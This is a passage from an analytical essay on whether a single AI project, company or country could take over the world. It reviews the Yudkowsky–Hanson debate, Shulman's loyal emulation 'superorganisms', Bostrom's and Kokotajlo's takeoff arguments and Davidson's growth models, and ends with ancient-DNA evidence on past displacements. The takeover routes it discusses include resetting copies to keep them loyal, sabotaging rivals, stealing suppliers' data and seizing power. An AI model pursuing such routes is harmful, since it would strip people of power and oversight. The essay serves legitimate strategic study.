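Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing and should have measured how fast good designs accumulate. A new type of wolf might use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better. It would replace the old type, but the same prey would then support fewer wolves, so the population would fall even though the design had improved. Yudkowsky saw farming as important mainly because it led to surpluses, full-time specialists and writing.

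The wolf example is a fair warning against equating progress with numbers, but Hanson's answer is still hard to rebut. If past changes in the search process did not produce visible speed-ups, there is no clear reason to expect the next one to. Takeover depends on output and power, so Yudkowsky's theory has to connect at some point with things that growth data can measure.

### Reference class tennis

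By 2012 Yudkowsky was calling this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a different set of past cases. Hanson used farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil used technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone who takes the outside view seems to arrive at a different reference class and a different answer.

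Yudkowsky accepted the outside view in ordinary cases. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* discusses students who could have better predicted when they would finish their work by asking when they had finished last time. He objected to using the phrase to end a discussion of specifics. The discussion under that post contains a useful test, which is to describe the past events without their shared label and then ask how much they suggest about AI. People began to plant crops, and over thousands of years the population grew faster. That seems to be little evidence about whether one company's software will get far ahead of the others'. The replicator comparison has the same weakness, since a molecule copying itself in a pool is also little evidence about software companies.

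Hanson worried that people who want to ignore a track record can always find something exceptional about their own case, as investors did during the dotcom boom. In 2013 he denied claiming that there was one true analogy. He wanted people to start with categories that a large research community had found useful, at least until there was substantial AI self-improvement to study directly.

This position is easier to defend than treating past transitions as a law. Holding it also means accepting that the growth record should count for less as we get direct evidence about AI.

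### A few large insights or many small ones

After the 2011 debate, Hanson described the key issue as "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the design of minds are. Their size determines how much a project gains by keeping one secret. Suppose AI performance can still improve a thousandfold. If that takes ten equal insights, each one doubles performance, and a project that keeps one secret performs twice as well as its rivals. If it takes a thousand, each adds about 0.7%, which is too little for anyone to notice.

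At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers were about ten major insights away from understanding intelligence. He thought that one or two advances like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees might be enough for an AI to outcompete the world. One of his reasons for expecting so few insights was the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of data, most of it probably junk, and its 30,000 or so genes have to build the whole body. That didn't seem to him to leave room for a thousand deep principles of thought.

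Hanson replied that a mind's power comes mostly from what it contains. He compared it to New York, which has badly placed roads and many other faults. A planner could design a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from everything already in it. Research on innovation also finds that most value comes from many small advances. Even Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI was held back mainly by a lack of knowledge.

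They also disagreed about speed. Yudkowsky noted that a laptop's processor takes about two billion steps a second and a neuron about 200. A mind like ours running a million times faster would live through a year in 31 seconds. Hanson agreed that computers are fast but replied that every rival would have them too, so speed could put AI far ahead of people without putting one project ahead of the others.

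### Whose predictions were better

The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews predictions from the debate that later events had tested. One was about Cyc, Lenat's attempt to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which is likelier to come first? | AI | Emulations | Yudkowsky |
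| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What drives progress? | Mostly algorithms | More computing power and content | Hanson |
| How much does existing human knowledge matter? | Little | A lot | Unclear |
| Few insights or many? | Few | Many | Hanson, on one reading |

The essay puts Hanson slightly ahead of Yudkowsky. AI developers converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. An improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Developers reuse parts of one model in another, and can sometimes merge two related models just by averaging their internal numbers. The computing power used in large training runs also doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, whereas Yudkowsky had suggested that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, might be powerful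 enough for a mind of roughly human ability.

The results on sharing matter most here, because they weaken the case for the barrier between AIs that Yudkowsky's argument needed. But they show only that rivals can use an improvement once they know about it. A project can still keep an improvement secret, and only the measured gaps between developers can show for how long.

The evidence on insights is more mixed than the score suggests. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson considered it weak evidence because he had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tasks. Neither man had clearly predicted how language models would work. They need an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest, but they learn from it with a fairly simple and general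 design, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Hanson was badly wrong here. He had expected AI to make use of Cyc well before it could make use of ordinary writing, and he had dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data to the right design.

Yudkowsky later said he had expected simple designs to generalise widely, but the essay's author searched the debate and found no clear prediction of this. Readers still disagree about several of the other verdicts. Neither man's record is good enough to settle who is right about takeover.

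The essay also predates the most relevant evidence. In 2023 it could still describe AI systems as not agent-like enough to trade knowledge with one another. By December 2026 they work as agents, sometimes in large teams, and at the leading companies they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. The loop in Yudkowsky's equation has started to close. So far, abilities have risen quickly over months and years, which resembles the middle course between a stall and an explosion within weeks that Yudkowsky thought improbable. He can fairly answer that people still direct much of the work, and that his forecast was about systems that redesign themselves without help.

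Progress has also come from a large industry with huge data centres. In 2011 Yudkowsky wrongly expected the decisive event to be somebody building the first prototype that really worked, with no need for a large industry. This reliance on industry makes a takeover from a basement much less likely. It reduces the risk from large companies and states less, because if ability depends on computing power, few projects can afford to compete, and one with far more computing power than the rest may not need a secret insight.

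## The case that a leader can pull away without a sudden leap

Some researchers accept much of Hanson's picture, in which many projects compete and most progress comes in small steps, but still think one leader could end up with most of the world. They argue that a leader could copy its best workers, that a lead of ordinary length matters more when everything moves faster, and that growth may favour whoever is largest.

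### Copies of one trusted mind

Carl Shulman made the argument about copying in 2008, in comments on Hanson's emulation scenario and in his own posts, all included in Hanson and Yudkowsky. Large organisations are hard to run partly because their members want different things. A project that can emulate brains could scan a few able people who share its aims and run a million copies of them, each starting with the original's aims. Shulman thought this would allow cartels with a combination of size and unity that no human group has had.

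In his version for a national government, the project tests some copies to destruction to find out how loyal they are. It regularly resets the working copies to an earlier saved state so that experience doesn't change their aims. Some copies control military robots and watch the population, and others work on making emulations more efficient. Copying also makes generations very short, which removes one of Hanson's three reasons for expecting smaller gains.

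Hanson answered that copies would quarrel and that firms would not select for loyalty. Shulman replied that resets limit how far copies can drift apart. He also thought that copies able to act as a cartel would earn their owner much more than copies that compete, so even a firm interested only in profit might select for loyalty. He doubted that the firm would stay private for long, because any government that understood what emulations could do to its economy and army would nationalise it.

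Hanson objected that Shulman's characters behave as if they were in a total war. If everyone expects rivals to seize power, everyone has a reason to try first, but firms and countries usually adopt cheaper technology just to make money. Shulman said he wanted treaties and inspections to avoid such a race. Hanson's point is a good reason not to treat a race as inevitable, but it isn't evidence about what the winner of a race could do.

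### Cheap researchers who make themselves cheaper

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, Shulman describes how a leader's advantage could build on itself. Let s be the researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations, h the project's hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as the software improves. Then

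ds/dt = h · e(s)

A few thousand human engineers do this work until the first cheap emulation arrives. After that, the project can add researchers by adding computers. In the simple case where e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. A project whose knowledge doubled every year could instead double it about every five weeks by renting ten times as many computers, or by having a government seize them.

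Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10,000 a year to run and could earn $100,000 working for someone else. If the project keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up $100,000 of revenue, the same amount a rival would pay to hire one. By this reasoning, cheap emulations make the leader rich but don't make its research any cheaper than a rival's. James Miller, another guest author in the debate, added that a rival with good prospects could raise all the money it needed from investors.

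Hanson is right if the leader can rent out as many engineers as it likes at $100,000 each. But if it is the only supplier, offering a million of them would push the price down. Renting out one more would then add less than $100,000 to its revenue, so it would give up less by keeping that engineer for research. Shulman also pointed out that selling the technology would mean losing sole control of it. The leader therefore has an advantage in research while its monopoly lasts, but most of that advantage disappears once several competitors sell the same thing.

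### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour loyal copies even if nobody set out to build a loyal army. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A superorganism is more productive mainly because it can delete its members freely. People do their best work when they are rested and interested. A superorganism could save an emulation in that state, copy it whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output several-fold on tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also teach a subject to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

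Shulman thinks some people would agree to this. He cites a survey of philosophers in which over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might not think of deletion as death if another copy carries on. A project would need only a few such people.

A superorganism might also take risks in war that people would not. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but lead to retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members as soon as it had built new hardware. He expects that if economies double every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power unless others allow them too.

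Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that successful species and organisations often have closely shared values on a small scale, as in a team or firm, but much less so on the scale of a nation. He also thinks that resetting every copy to a single version would lose what the others had learned. If one copy works as an accountant and another as an engineer, each learns things the other doesn't, and there may be no easy way to merge the two minds. Letting the copies specialise without resets would keep that knowledge but let their values drift. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would secure most of the gains more efficiently. He expects organisations of emulations to be somewhat larger than today's, but not to span the world.

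A superorganism might avoid part of this problem by treating its members differently depending on their jobs. It could reset its soldiers and police every day, since their loyalty matters most for a takeover, while letting its researchers specialise for years and having them write down what they learn.

But the world could contain several very united organisations, none of them able to overrule the rest. Shulman himself describes how two superorganisms that distrust each other could keep a treaty. Joint teams of copies from both sides would inspect each country, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from taking secrets home. To take over, an organisation would need a lead over the others as well as unity.

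In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk in Oxford in January 2010, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to any intelligent software that could replace human labour, not only copies of human brains. Copies of a trained AI model also start out identical, so they share any flaw that testing missed. An owner who relied on them to take over the world might therefore find that none of them was loyal.

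### When a lead outlasts the transition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He compares the gap between the first project and the second with the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes some intermediate time, either could happen.

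Bostrom uses past technology races to estimate how far the leading AI project would be ahead of the next. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If gaps between AI projects also range from a few months to a few years, and the transition takes a few weeks, the leading project would usually complete it before any other project started its own. But the races he lists were between rival states, so they are a weaker guide to companies that hire one another's staff and sell to the same customers.

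Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the implication that a slow transition is fairly safe. A soft takeoff is a transition spread over years instead of days. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, thinks that whether a lead is decisive depends on how much technology changes during it, not on how many months it lasts. He has since suggested that over the past century or so a lead of 20 years in military technology, or perhaps 40, would have been decisive. If AI makes technology advance 100 times as fast, a six-month lead is equivalent to 50 years of progress at the earlier pace.

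The same six-month lead gives a much smaller economic advantage. If the economy also grew 100 times as fast, a doubling time of 15 years would shrink to about eight weeks, and six months would contain 3.3 doublings. That would take a company from 1% of world output to about 9% if nobody else grew. This is far from most of the world's output, but a company with weapons 50 years ahead of everyone else's might not need that much. A takeover by force could therefore require a much shorter lead than a takeover by growth, if the company could build enough of the weapons before a government stopped it.

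### A larger economy that grows faster

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, asks how far growth could go without any fighting. He expects growth to keep speeding up after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which for him includes the automation of physical as well as mental work. An economy could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. As an illustration he uses the equation

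Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the y² case of Yudkowsky's feedback loop. With k = 1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the two economies develop as follows.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
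|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 | 98% |

At time 0.5 the larger economy becomes infinite, so no real economy could follow the equation that far. But the table shows how a country could pull away without a leap or a secret. The smaller economy follows the same curve half a unit of time later. That delay stays constant, but the larger economy's lead grows because doublings get shorter and more of them fit into the delay.

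Davidson also gives an example in which one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the larger country about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the other's.

The result depends on growth continuing to accelerate. In Hanson's model, the economy jumps to a faster growth rate and stays there, so the leader stops gaining on the others once they have made the jump too. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

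### Trade and the 50% threshold

The equation assumes that each country grows in isolation. If countries trade, Davidson argues, we should apply it to trading blocs instead. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the starting sizes would be 1 and 3, and by time 0.3 the American share would have fallen below 5%. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trade. A smaller country would also struggle to bargain its way to half, because it can't credibly threaten to stop trading if that would shrink its own share.

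Davidson thinks a leader in AI might still pull away. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73% of world output. The same increase would take China from about 20% to two-thirds.

An alliance might already have a majority. Forethought estimates the American share at about 25%, the European Union's at 15%, Japan's at 4%, Britain's at 3%, Canada's at 2% and Australia's at 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so the alliance would lose its majority without Australia. The figures are rounded, so the true total could easily be below half.

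A country that stopped trading would lose output, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had produced most of the world's output would still do so. It could also cut trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. If output was going to double every year or even every week, a short period of slower growth might seem a minor loss.

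However, the country that left might lose much more than the rest of the world, which could go on trading within itself. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost nothing, a starting share of 60% would fall to a third. The leader would need to start with more than 75% to keep a majority. The real threshold may therefore be well above half, depending on how many essential goods the leader can't make and how long it would take to learn to make them.

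### Copying at machine speed

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. A leader that sells anything will find copying hard to prevent. A competitor can pay to use the leader's model and train its own on the answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. Even an announcement can help competitors. When OpenAI presented its o1 model, it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power, which Davidson thinks made similar systems much easier to build.

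To prevent copying, a government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. The buyer and seller both benefit from a sale, and neither has a reason to care that the buyer's country also learns something about the technology. Davidson doubts that the United States in its present form, with its companies competing for customers, would block such sales. He thinks a small group that had seized power might block them if obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy. An alliance might also do so by extending today's chip export controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries.

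Kokotajlo thought Davidson overstated the difficulty. Human engineers take months or years to reverse-engineer a new product and start making it. If the leader's technology is advancing 100 times as fast as usual, the product would be obsolete by then. He also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the sensitive knowledge instead of employees whom a rival could hire or bribe.

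Davidson answered that if AI speeds up invention 100 times, it should speed up copying about as much, since a copier has similar help and starts with more clues. He also guessed that spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling products and publishing results account for more. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would be fast if every country had equally good AI, but he was imagining a leader that stays at least a few months ahead. Davidson then estimated that on the timeline in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He conceded that a follower might well be too slow to catch up during the burst of software progress.

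The outcome after the burst is less clear. Davidson expects software progress to run out of easy gains eventually. Other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they might have time to catch up if factories and robots still had years of rapid growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the industrial growth to begin before the software progress ends. He thinks the leader could already own more than half of the physical capital that matters for further growth by the time rivals have similar AI. Davidson agreed that the leader could then outgrow everyone else, but found it hard to know whether physical capital would be doubling in under three months by then.

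Hanson supposes that a first mover's advantage lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time. Davidson suggests this could be true because the tools for copying improve along with the tools for inventing. But the leader may control the best copying tools. If several American companies compete to sell advanced AI in Germany, German firms can use it to copy American products. A single company with a monopoly could refuse to sell its AI for that purpose. Competition among the leading companies may therefore matter more for diffusion than how far the leading country is ahead of the next.

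### Keeping a majority together

An alliance that outgrew the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. A group of 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the seventh round would leave a group of two. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

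Davidson doesn't think this would necessarily stop them. People join coups despite the risk that someone will later overthrow them too. Members of an alliance may share an ideology, such as support for democracy, which a smaller group would not have a similar reason to abandon. They might also use AI to make binding promises. In a single country, the government can also stop part of the economy from breaking away. But it can do this only while it is stronger than the people who own the AI, and a company responsible for much of the country's growth would be hard to control.

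A leader could use space to make a temporary majority of world output permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that used all the sun's energy could in principle be about a billion times as large, which is 30 doublings. If each country claimed a share of space in proportion to its output, their relative sizes would stay the same. A leader with 90% of output that did nothing to secure its lead would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. If it claimed 90% of the solar system before then, it would keep its advantage even after they had the same technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything by getting to space early.

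Even a very large share of world output might not let a country dominate the others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States can't dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that leaving this out was an oversight. An economy that kept doubling might eventually produce a way to destroy or block an opponent's weapons. Until then, the leader could have most of the world's output without a decisive strategic advantage.

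### One company against the rest of the world

Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible" that one could. A company can prevent diffusion more easily than a country can, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Davidson suggests it might get a temporary lead by automating AI research first. It could then extend the lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. The monopoly would give it control of nearly all the world's mental work, but not of the world's factories.

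Davidson originally assumed that the company would need to overtake the rest of the world combined in physical capital before a rival matched its AI. After that, whichever side built more machines would learn more about building them and would improve faster. The table adds more doubling times to the earlier example, in which a company with $1 trillion of capital has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion.

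| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Only the scenario in the first row succeeds, and Davidson at first expected the one in the last row. He later decided that the nine months should begin when the burst of software progress ends, because rivals can't fully match the company's AI before then. By then the company would also have better AI and more experience with robots, so a doubling time of a month would be easier to achieve.

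He then suggested that the most plausible scenarios have a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time that starts at about a month and gets shorter. The shortening matters most. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, or about 4% of the world's capital. If it halved after every three doublings, the company would overtake the rest of the world in about four months. But its capital would by then be doubling in less than three days, and it is hard to imagine mines and factories growing that fast.

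The company would also need help from existing businesses. Davidson's example is ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are essential for making cutting-edge chips. ASML could demand a large part of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could avoid depending on ASML's cooperation by buying the company, stealing its data, or paying its suppliers to help build rival machines. Davidson replied that firms like ASML already guard against theft by keeping data on offline machines and in people's heads, and that working with the suppliers would still take many months.

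He accepted that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leader could keep everyone else from developing comparable AI for years, for example by sabotage. He called this probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. He would still bet against a single company on economic grounds, though he rated its chances higher than he had when he wrote the paper. His calculation also requires governments not to intervene while a private company acquires more industrial capacity than any of them.

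## Who gained when humans spread and when farming began

Hanson and his critics disagree about how quickly AI would spread from one project to another. Hanson bases his view partly on how earlier advances spread. In his 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he called early humans' advantage over other species decisive, and the first farmers' advantage over other people significant but not decisive.

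Geneticists have read DNA from thousands of ancient skeletons. The DNA shows whose descendants survived but not who was rich or who gave orders, so it is better evidence about displacement than about power.

### Several populations within Africa

Genetic evidence now points to humans descending from several populations that mixed. The usual account used to be that one population in one part of Africa grew and replaced everyone else, which would have been a clear case of a small group capturing the gains.

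*A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) analysed one genome from each of 26 populations around the world. Everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and the number of differences between the copies at a given place shows roughly how long ago they shared an ancestor. How this age changes along the chromosome helps to show whether our ancestors formed one population or had split into two. A split fitted all 26 genomes better than a single population. The best estimate is that two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing about 80% of our ancestry and the other about 20%.

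The model allows only one split and one merger, and the real history was probably more complicated. In tests on simulated data, the method tended to underestimate the smaller population's share when that share was large. Natural selection seems to have removed some of the smaller population's DNA after the merger. Even so, everyone alive today descends from both populations. The larger population was also the main ancestor of the Neanderthals, whom modern humans later replaced.

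In *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2025) investigated where in Africa our ancestors lived. They used 1,242 dated archaeological finds and reconstructions of past climate to estimate which areas people could have inhabited at different times. Then they simulated populations moving across this map and compared the results with the genomes of 71 African hunter-gatherers. They estimated a 52% probability that the population was already spread across the continent at the start, compared with 26% that it started in southern Africa, 21% in the north and 1% in the east.

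That makes a single starting region only slightly less likely than not. But all four starting points led to nearly the same population pattern from 200,000 years ago on. An earlier paper, *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (2023), also found that expansion from a single well-mixed population fits the genetic data poorly.

The foragers of southern Africa were not replaced while modern humans were replacing Neanderthals in Europe. In *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (2025), Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Their ancestors had separated from those of other people about 300,000 years ago, and the DNA shows no sign of newcomers until about 1,400 years ago.

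### The expansion out of Africa

Outside Africa, the evidence points more toward one population capturing the gains. *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* uses a neural network to find the simulated history that best matches the genomes of living people. In that history, the ancestors of all non-Africans separated from African populations about 62,000 years ago and went through a severe bottleneck, meaning that few people from that period have descendants today.

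The people whom modern humans met as they spread left little ancestry in later populations. Neanderthals lived from Spain to Siberia and died out about 40,000 years ago, after several thousand years alongside modern humans. Denisovans were a related group in Asia. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) examined the DNA of 715 ancient Europeans. Neanderthal ancestry averaged 2.4% in the 102 foragers and 2.1% in the 613 farmers. People outside sub-Saharan Africa still have about 2%. The Papua New Guinean model gives a higher Neanderthal figure, about 4%, and adds about 3.2% from Denisovans for Papua New Guineans.

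Tsoupas and colleagues also simulated Neanderthals and modern humans meeting across a map of Europe. The simulations matched the DNA best when about 0.6% of contacts between the two groups led to fertile children. The surviving 2% Neanderthal ancestry probably understates how much the groups mixed at first. The share may have been 6% to 10% for the first few generations, before natural selection removed much of it.

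In terms of ancestry, one species gained nearly everything. Several populations within Africa contributed to it. Outside Africa, most of the gains went to the descendants of one small population, who had begun to split into separate populations by about 51,000 years ago in the Papua New Guinean model. Long before anyone reached the Americas, these descendants lived in scattered bands that could not have acted as a single group.

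### Replacement without a growth transition

The disappearance of the Neanderthals is an awkward test of Hanson's claim because it happened long after the transition to humans. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he dates that transition to about two million years ago, long before Neanderthals or modern humans existed. Neanderthals were foragers who made tools, so they were in the same growth mode as the people who replaced them. That mode had a doubling time of about 224,000 years, so the 20,000 years in which modern humans spread out of Africa and the Neanderthals disappeared were less than a tenth of a doubling.

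The first movers in Hanson's foraging mode were humans who lived about two million years ago, and their descendants included modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans. Nobody has recovered human DNA anywhere near that old, so geneticists can't measure how concentrated the gains were then. The Neanderthal share of DNA in people outside Africa, about 2%, reflects a much later encounter between two branches of those descendants.

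This removes the best-documented case of near-total replacement from the record of growth transitions, which helps Hanson's argument a little. But the case also shows that one group can almost completely replace another without any visible change in the growth rate.

The Neanderthal case also weakens Hanson's argument that humans won so completely because their genes could not cross the species boundary, since genes passed between modern humans and Neanderthals in both directions. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, reviews evidence that Neanderthals had already received about 5% of their ancestry from the modern human lineage between 200,000 and 300,000 years ago. Neanderthals died out even though they shared some genes with modern humans and also shared the Levallois technique, in which a toolmaker shapes a stone so that the next blow knocks off a flake of the planned form.

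### Where farming began

The first farmers belonged to several separate groups, although Hanson's description of them in IEEE Spectrum sounds like capture by one small group. He writes that a few of the world's 4 million people settled down to farm, and that their communities soon made up most of the world's population. Archaeologists usually count around ten regions where people domesticated plants without learning how from anyone else, though the number depends on whether one counts neighbouring regions separately. People began doing this about 11,000 years ago in the Middle East and China, and 5,000 years ago or less in eastern North America and West Africa. The dates for Mexico, South America and New Guinea fall in between.

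The oldest known remains of millet seeds come from a site about 11,000 years old on the edge of the North China Plain. *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* (2026) presents DNA from people who lived there and at two other sites, which suggests that the region's farmers descended from local foragers. Even within the Middle East, people with clearly different ancestry took up farming in several places.

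If farming doubled the population about every 900 years, as in Hanson's model, the Middle East was more than six doublings ahead of eastern North America. That lead would have been overwhelming if the two peoples had been neighbours. For thousands of years it made no difference to North Americans, because nobody from the Middle East or Europe could bring farming families across the Atlantic in large numbers. When Europeans crossed the ocean after 1492, their crops, animals, weapons and diseases helped them displace much of the population. So independent invention spread the early gains from farming among different peoples partly because those peoples could not reach one another.

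### How farming crossed Europe

Hanson estimated at Jane Street that copying accounted for about half of farming's spread. Archaeologists argued for decades about whether copying or migration mattered more in Europe. Excavations can show when farming reached a place, but it is often hard to tell whether the farmers were newcomers or locals who had learned to farm.

In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) combined archaeological dates with DNA from 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. They built a simulation in which individual people move, have children, age and compete for food, and foragers can learn to farm from nearby farmers. They then looked for the rate of learning that best matched the DNA data.

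Farming took about 3,000 years to spread 3,000 kilometres. The original farmers' share of ancestry fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres. The model used by LaPolice and colleagues fit the evidence best when every 1,000 farmers at the frontier converted about one forager a year. That estimate stayed between about 0.7 and 1.3 foragers when they changed the map, the route or the period. Conversion at this rate made farming spread only about 0.5% faster than it would have through migration and births alone.

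A rough example shows why foragers learning to farm made so little difference. Suppose 1,000 farmers at the frontier grow in number by a quarter each 25-year generation. In one generation, births add 250 people, while converts add only 25. Even this conversion rate is an upper limit, because marriages between farmers and foragers could have had the same effect on ancestry as learning. If no foragers learned from their neighbours, the DNA would fit about 98% of couples having both partners from the same group.

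*Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) reports that overall, about 80% of the ancestry of Europe's early farming populations came from the incoming farmers and about 20% from local foragers. The foragers' share rose over time as farming communities absorbed the groups that remained. Hanson's estimate that half of farming's spread came from copying is therefore much too high for Europe. It could still be about right for the world as a whole, because foragers in the regions where farming began took it up themselves.

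The European evidence also raises a problem for Hanson's view that displacement happens mainly when people can't share information. Farming was hard to keep secret, since foragers could watch farmers sow and harvest, and some traded with them or married them. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the two groups kept apart for ecological, economic or cultural reasons. Foragers who took up farming also had to give up their way of life and find land before the growing villages took it. A technique that isn't secret can still spread mainly by displacement if its users multiply faster than others adopt it.

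### Where foragers lasted longer

Incoming farmers replaced 70% to 100% of the earlier ancestry in most of Europe, but about half of it survived for some 3,000 years longer in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, in what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) report this in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, a study of the DNA of 112 people who lived there between 8500 and 1700 BCE.

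Farmers settled on the fertile soils just to the south around 5500 BCE. The wetland people did not fully adopt farming until about 4200 BCE, and even then they kept hunting and fishing. They seem to have learned to farm partly by taking in women from farming communities. Olalde and colleagues could trace the male line of 43 men, and all 43 had a Y chromosome typical of European foragers. They also traced 71 female lines, 50 of which came from farmers.

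The wetland people took about 1,300 years to adopt their neighbours' farming, or about one and a half doublings at the pace of farming growth. They survived because early farming worked badly on wet ground and the wetlands offered plenty of other food. A slow follower may be fairly safe if the leader has little use for what the follower owns.

This safety ended around 2500 BCE, when people whom archaeologists call Bell Beaker users, after the shape of their pots, spread through the region. Olalde and colleagues estimate that they got only 13% to 18% of their ancestry from the local population and most of the rest from migrants whose ancestors had come from the steppe, the grasslands of eastern Europe. Some moved on to Britain, where newcomers, mainly from this group, replaced 90% to 100% of the existing farmers' ancestry. Those farmers were largely descended from the people who had brought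 farming across Europe. Both groups in Britain already farmed, so this was another near-total replacement within a single growth mode.

Farming reached southern Africa much later, with the Bantu expansion. Between 4,000 and 5,000 years ago, farmers speaking related languages began to spread from what is now the Nigeria-Cameroon border, and their descendants eventually settled much of central, eastern and southern Africa. Herders from eastern Africa also moved south. In the sample Jakobsson and colleagues studied, incoming ancestry first appears about 1,300 years ago.

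Sixteen people in that sample lived between 600 and 100 years ago. Two had only the ancient southern African ancestry, and eight had mostly that ancestry with some from eastern Africa or Europe. The other six had substantial western African ancestry, as expected from the Bantu expansion, and only a little ancient southern African ancestry. Jakobsson and colleagues also studied 25 living Khoe-San people, members of the region's indigenous foraging and herding groups, whom an earlier study had chosen for having the least mixed ancestry. About 79% of their ancestry came from the ancient population.

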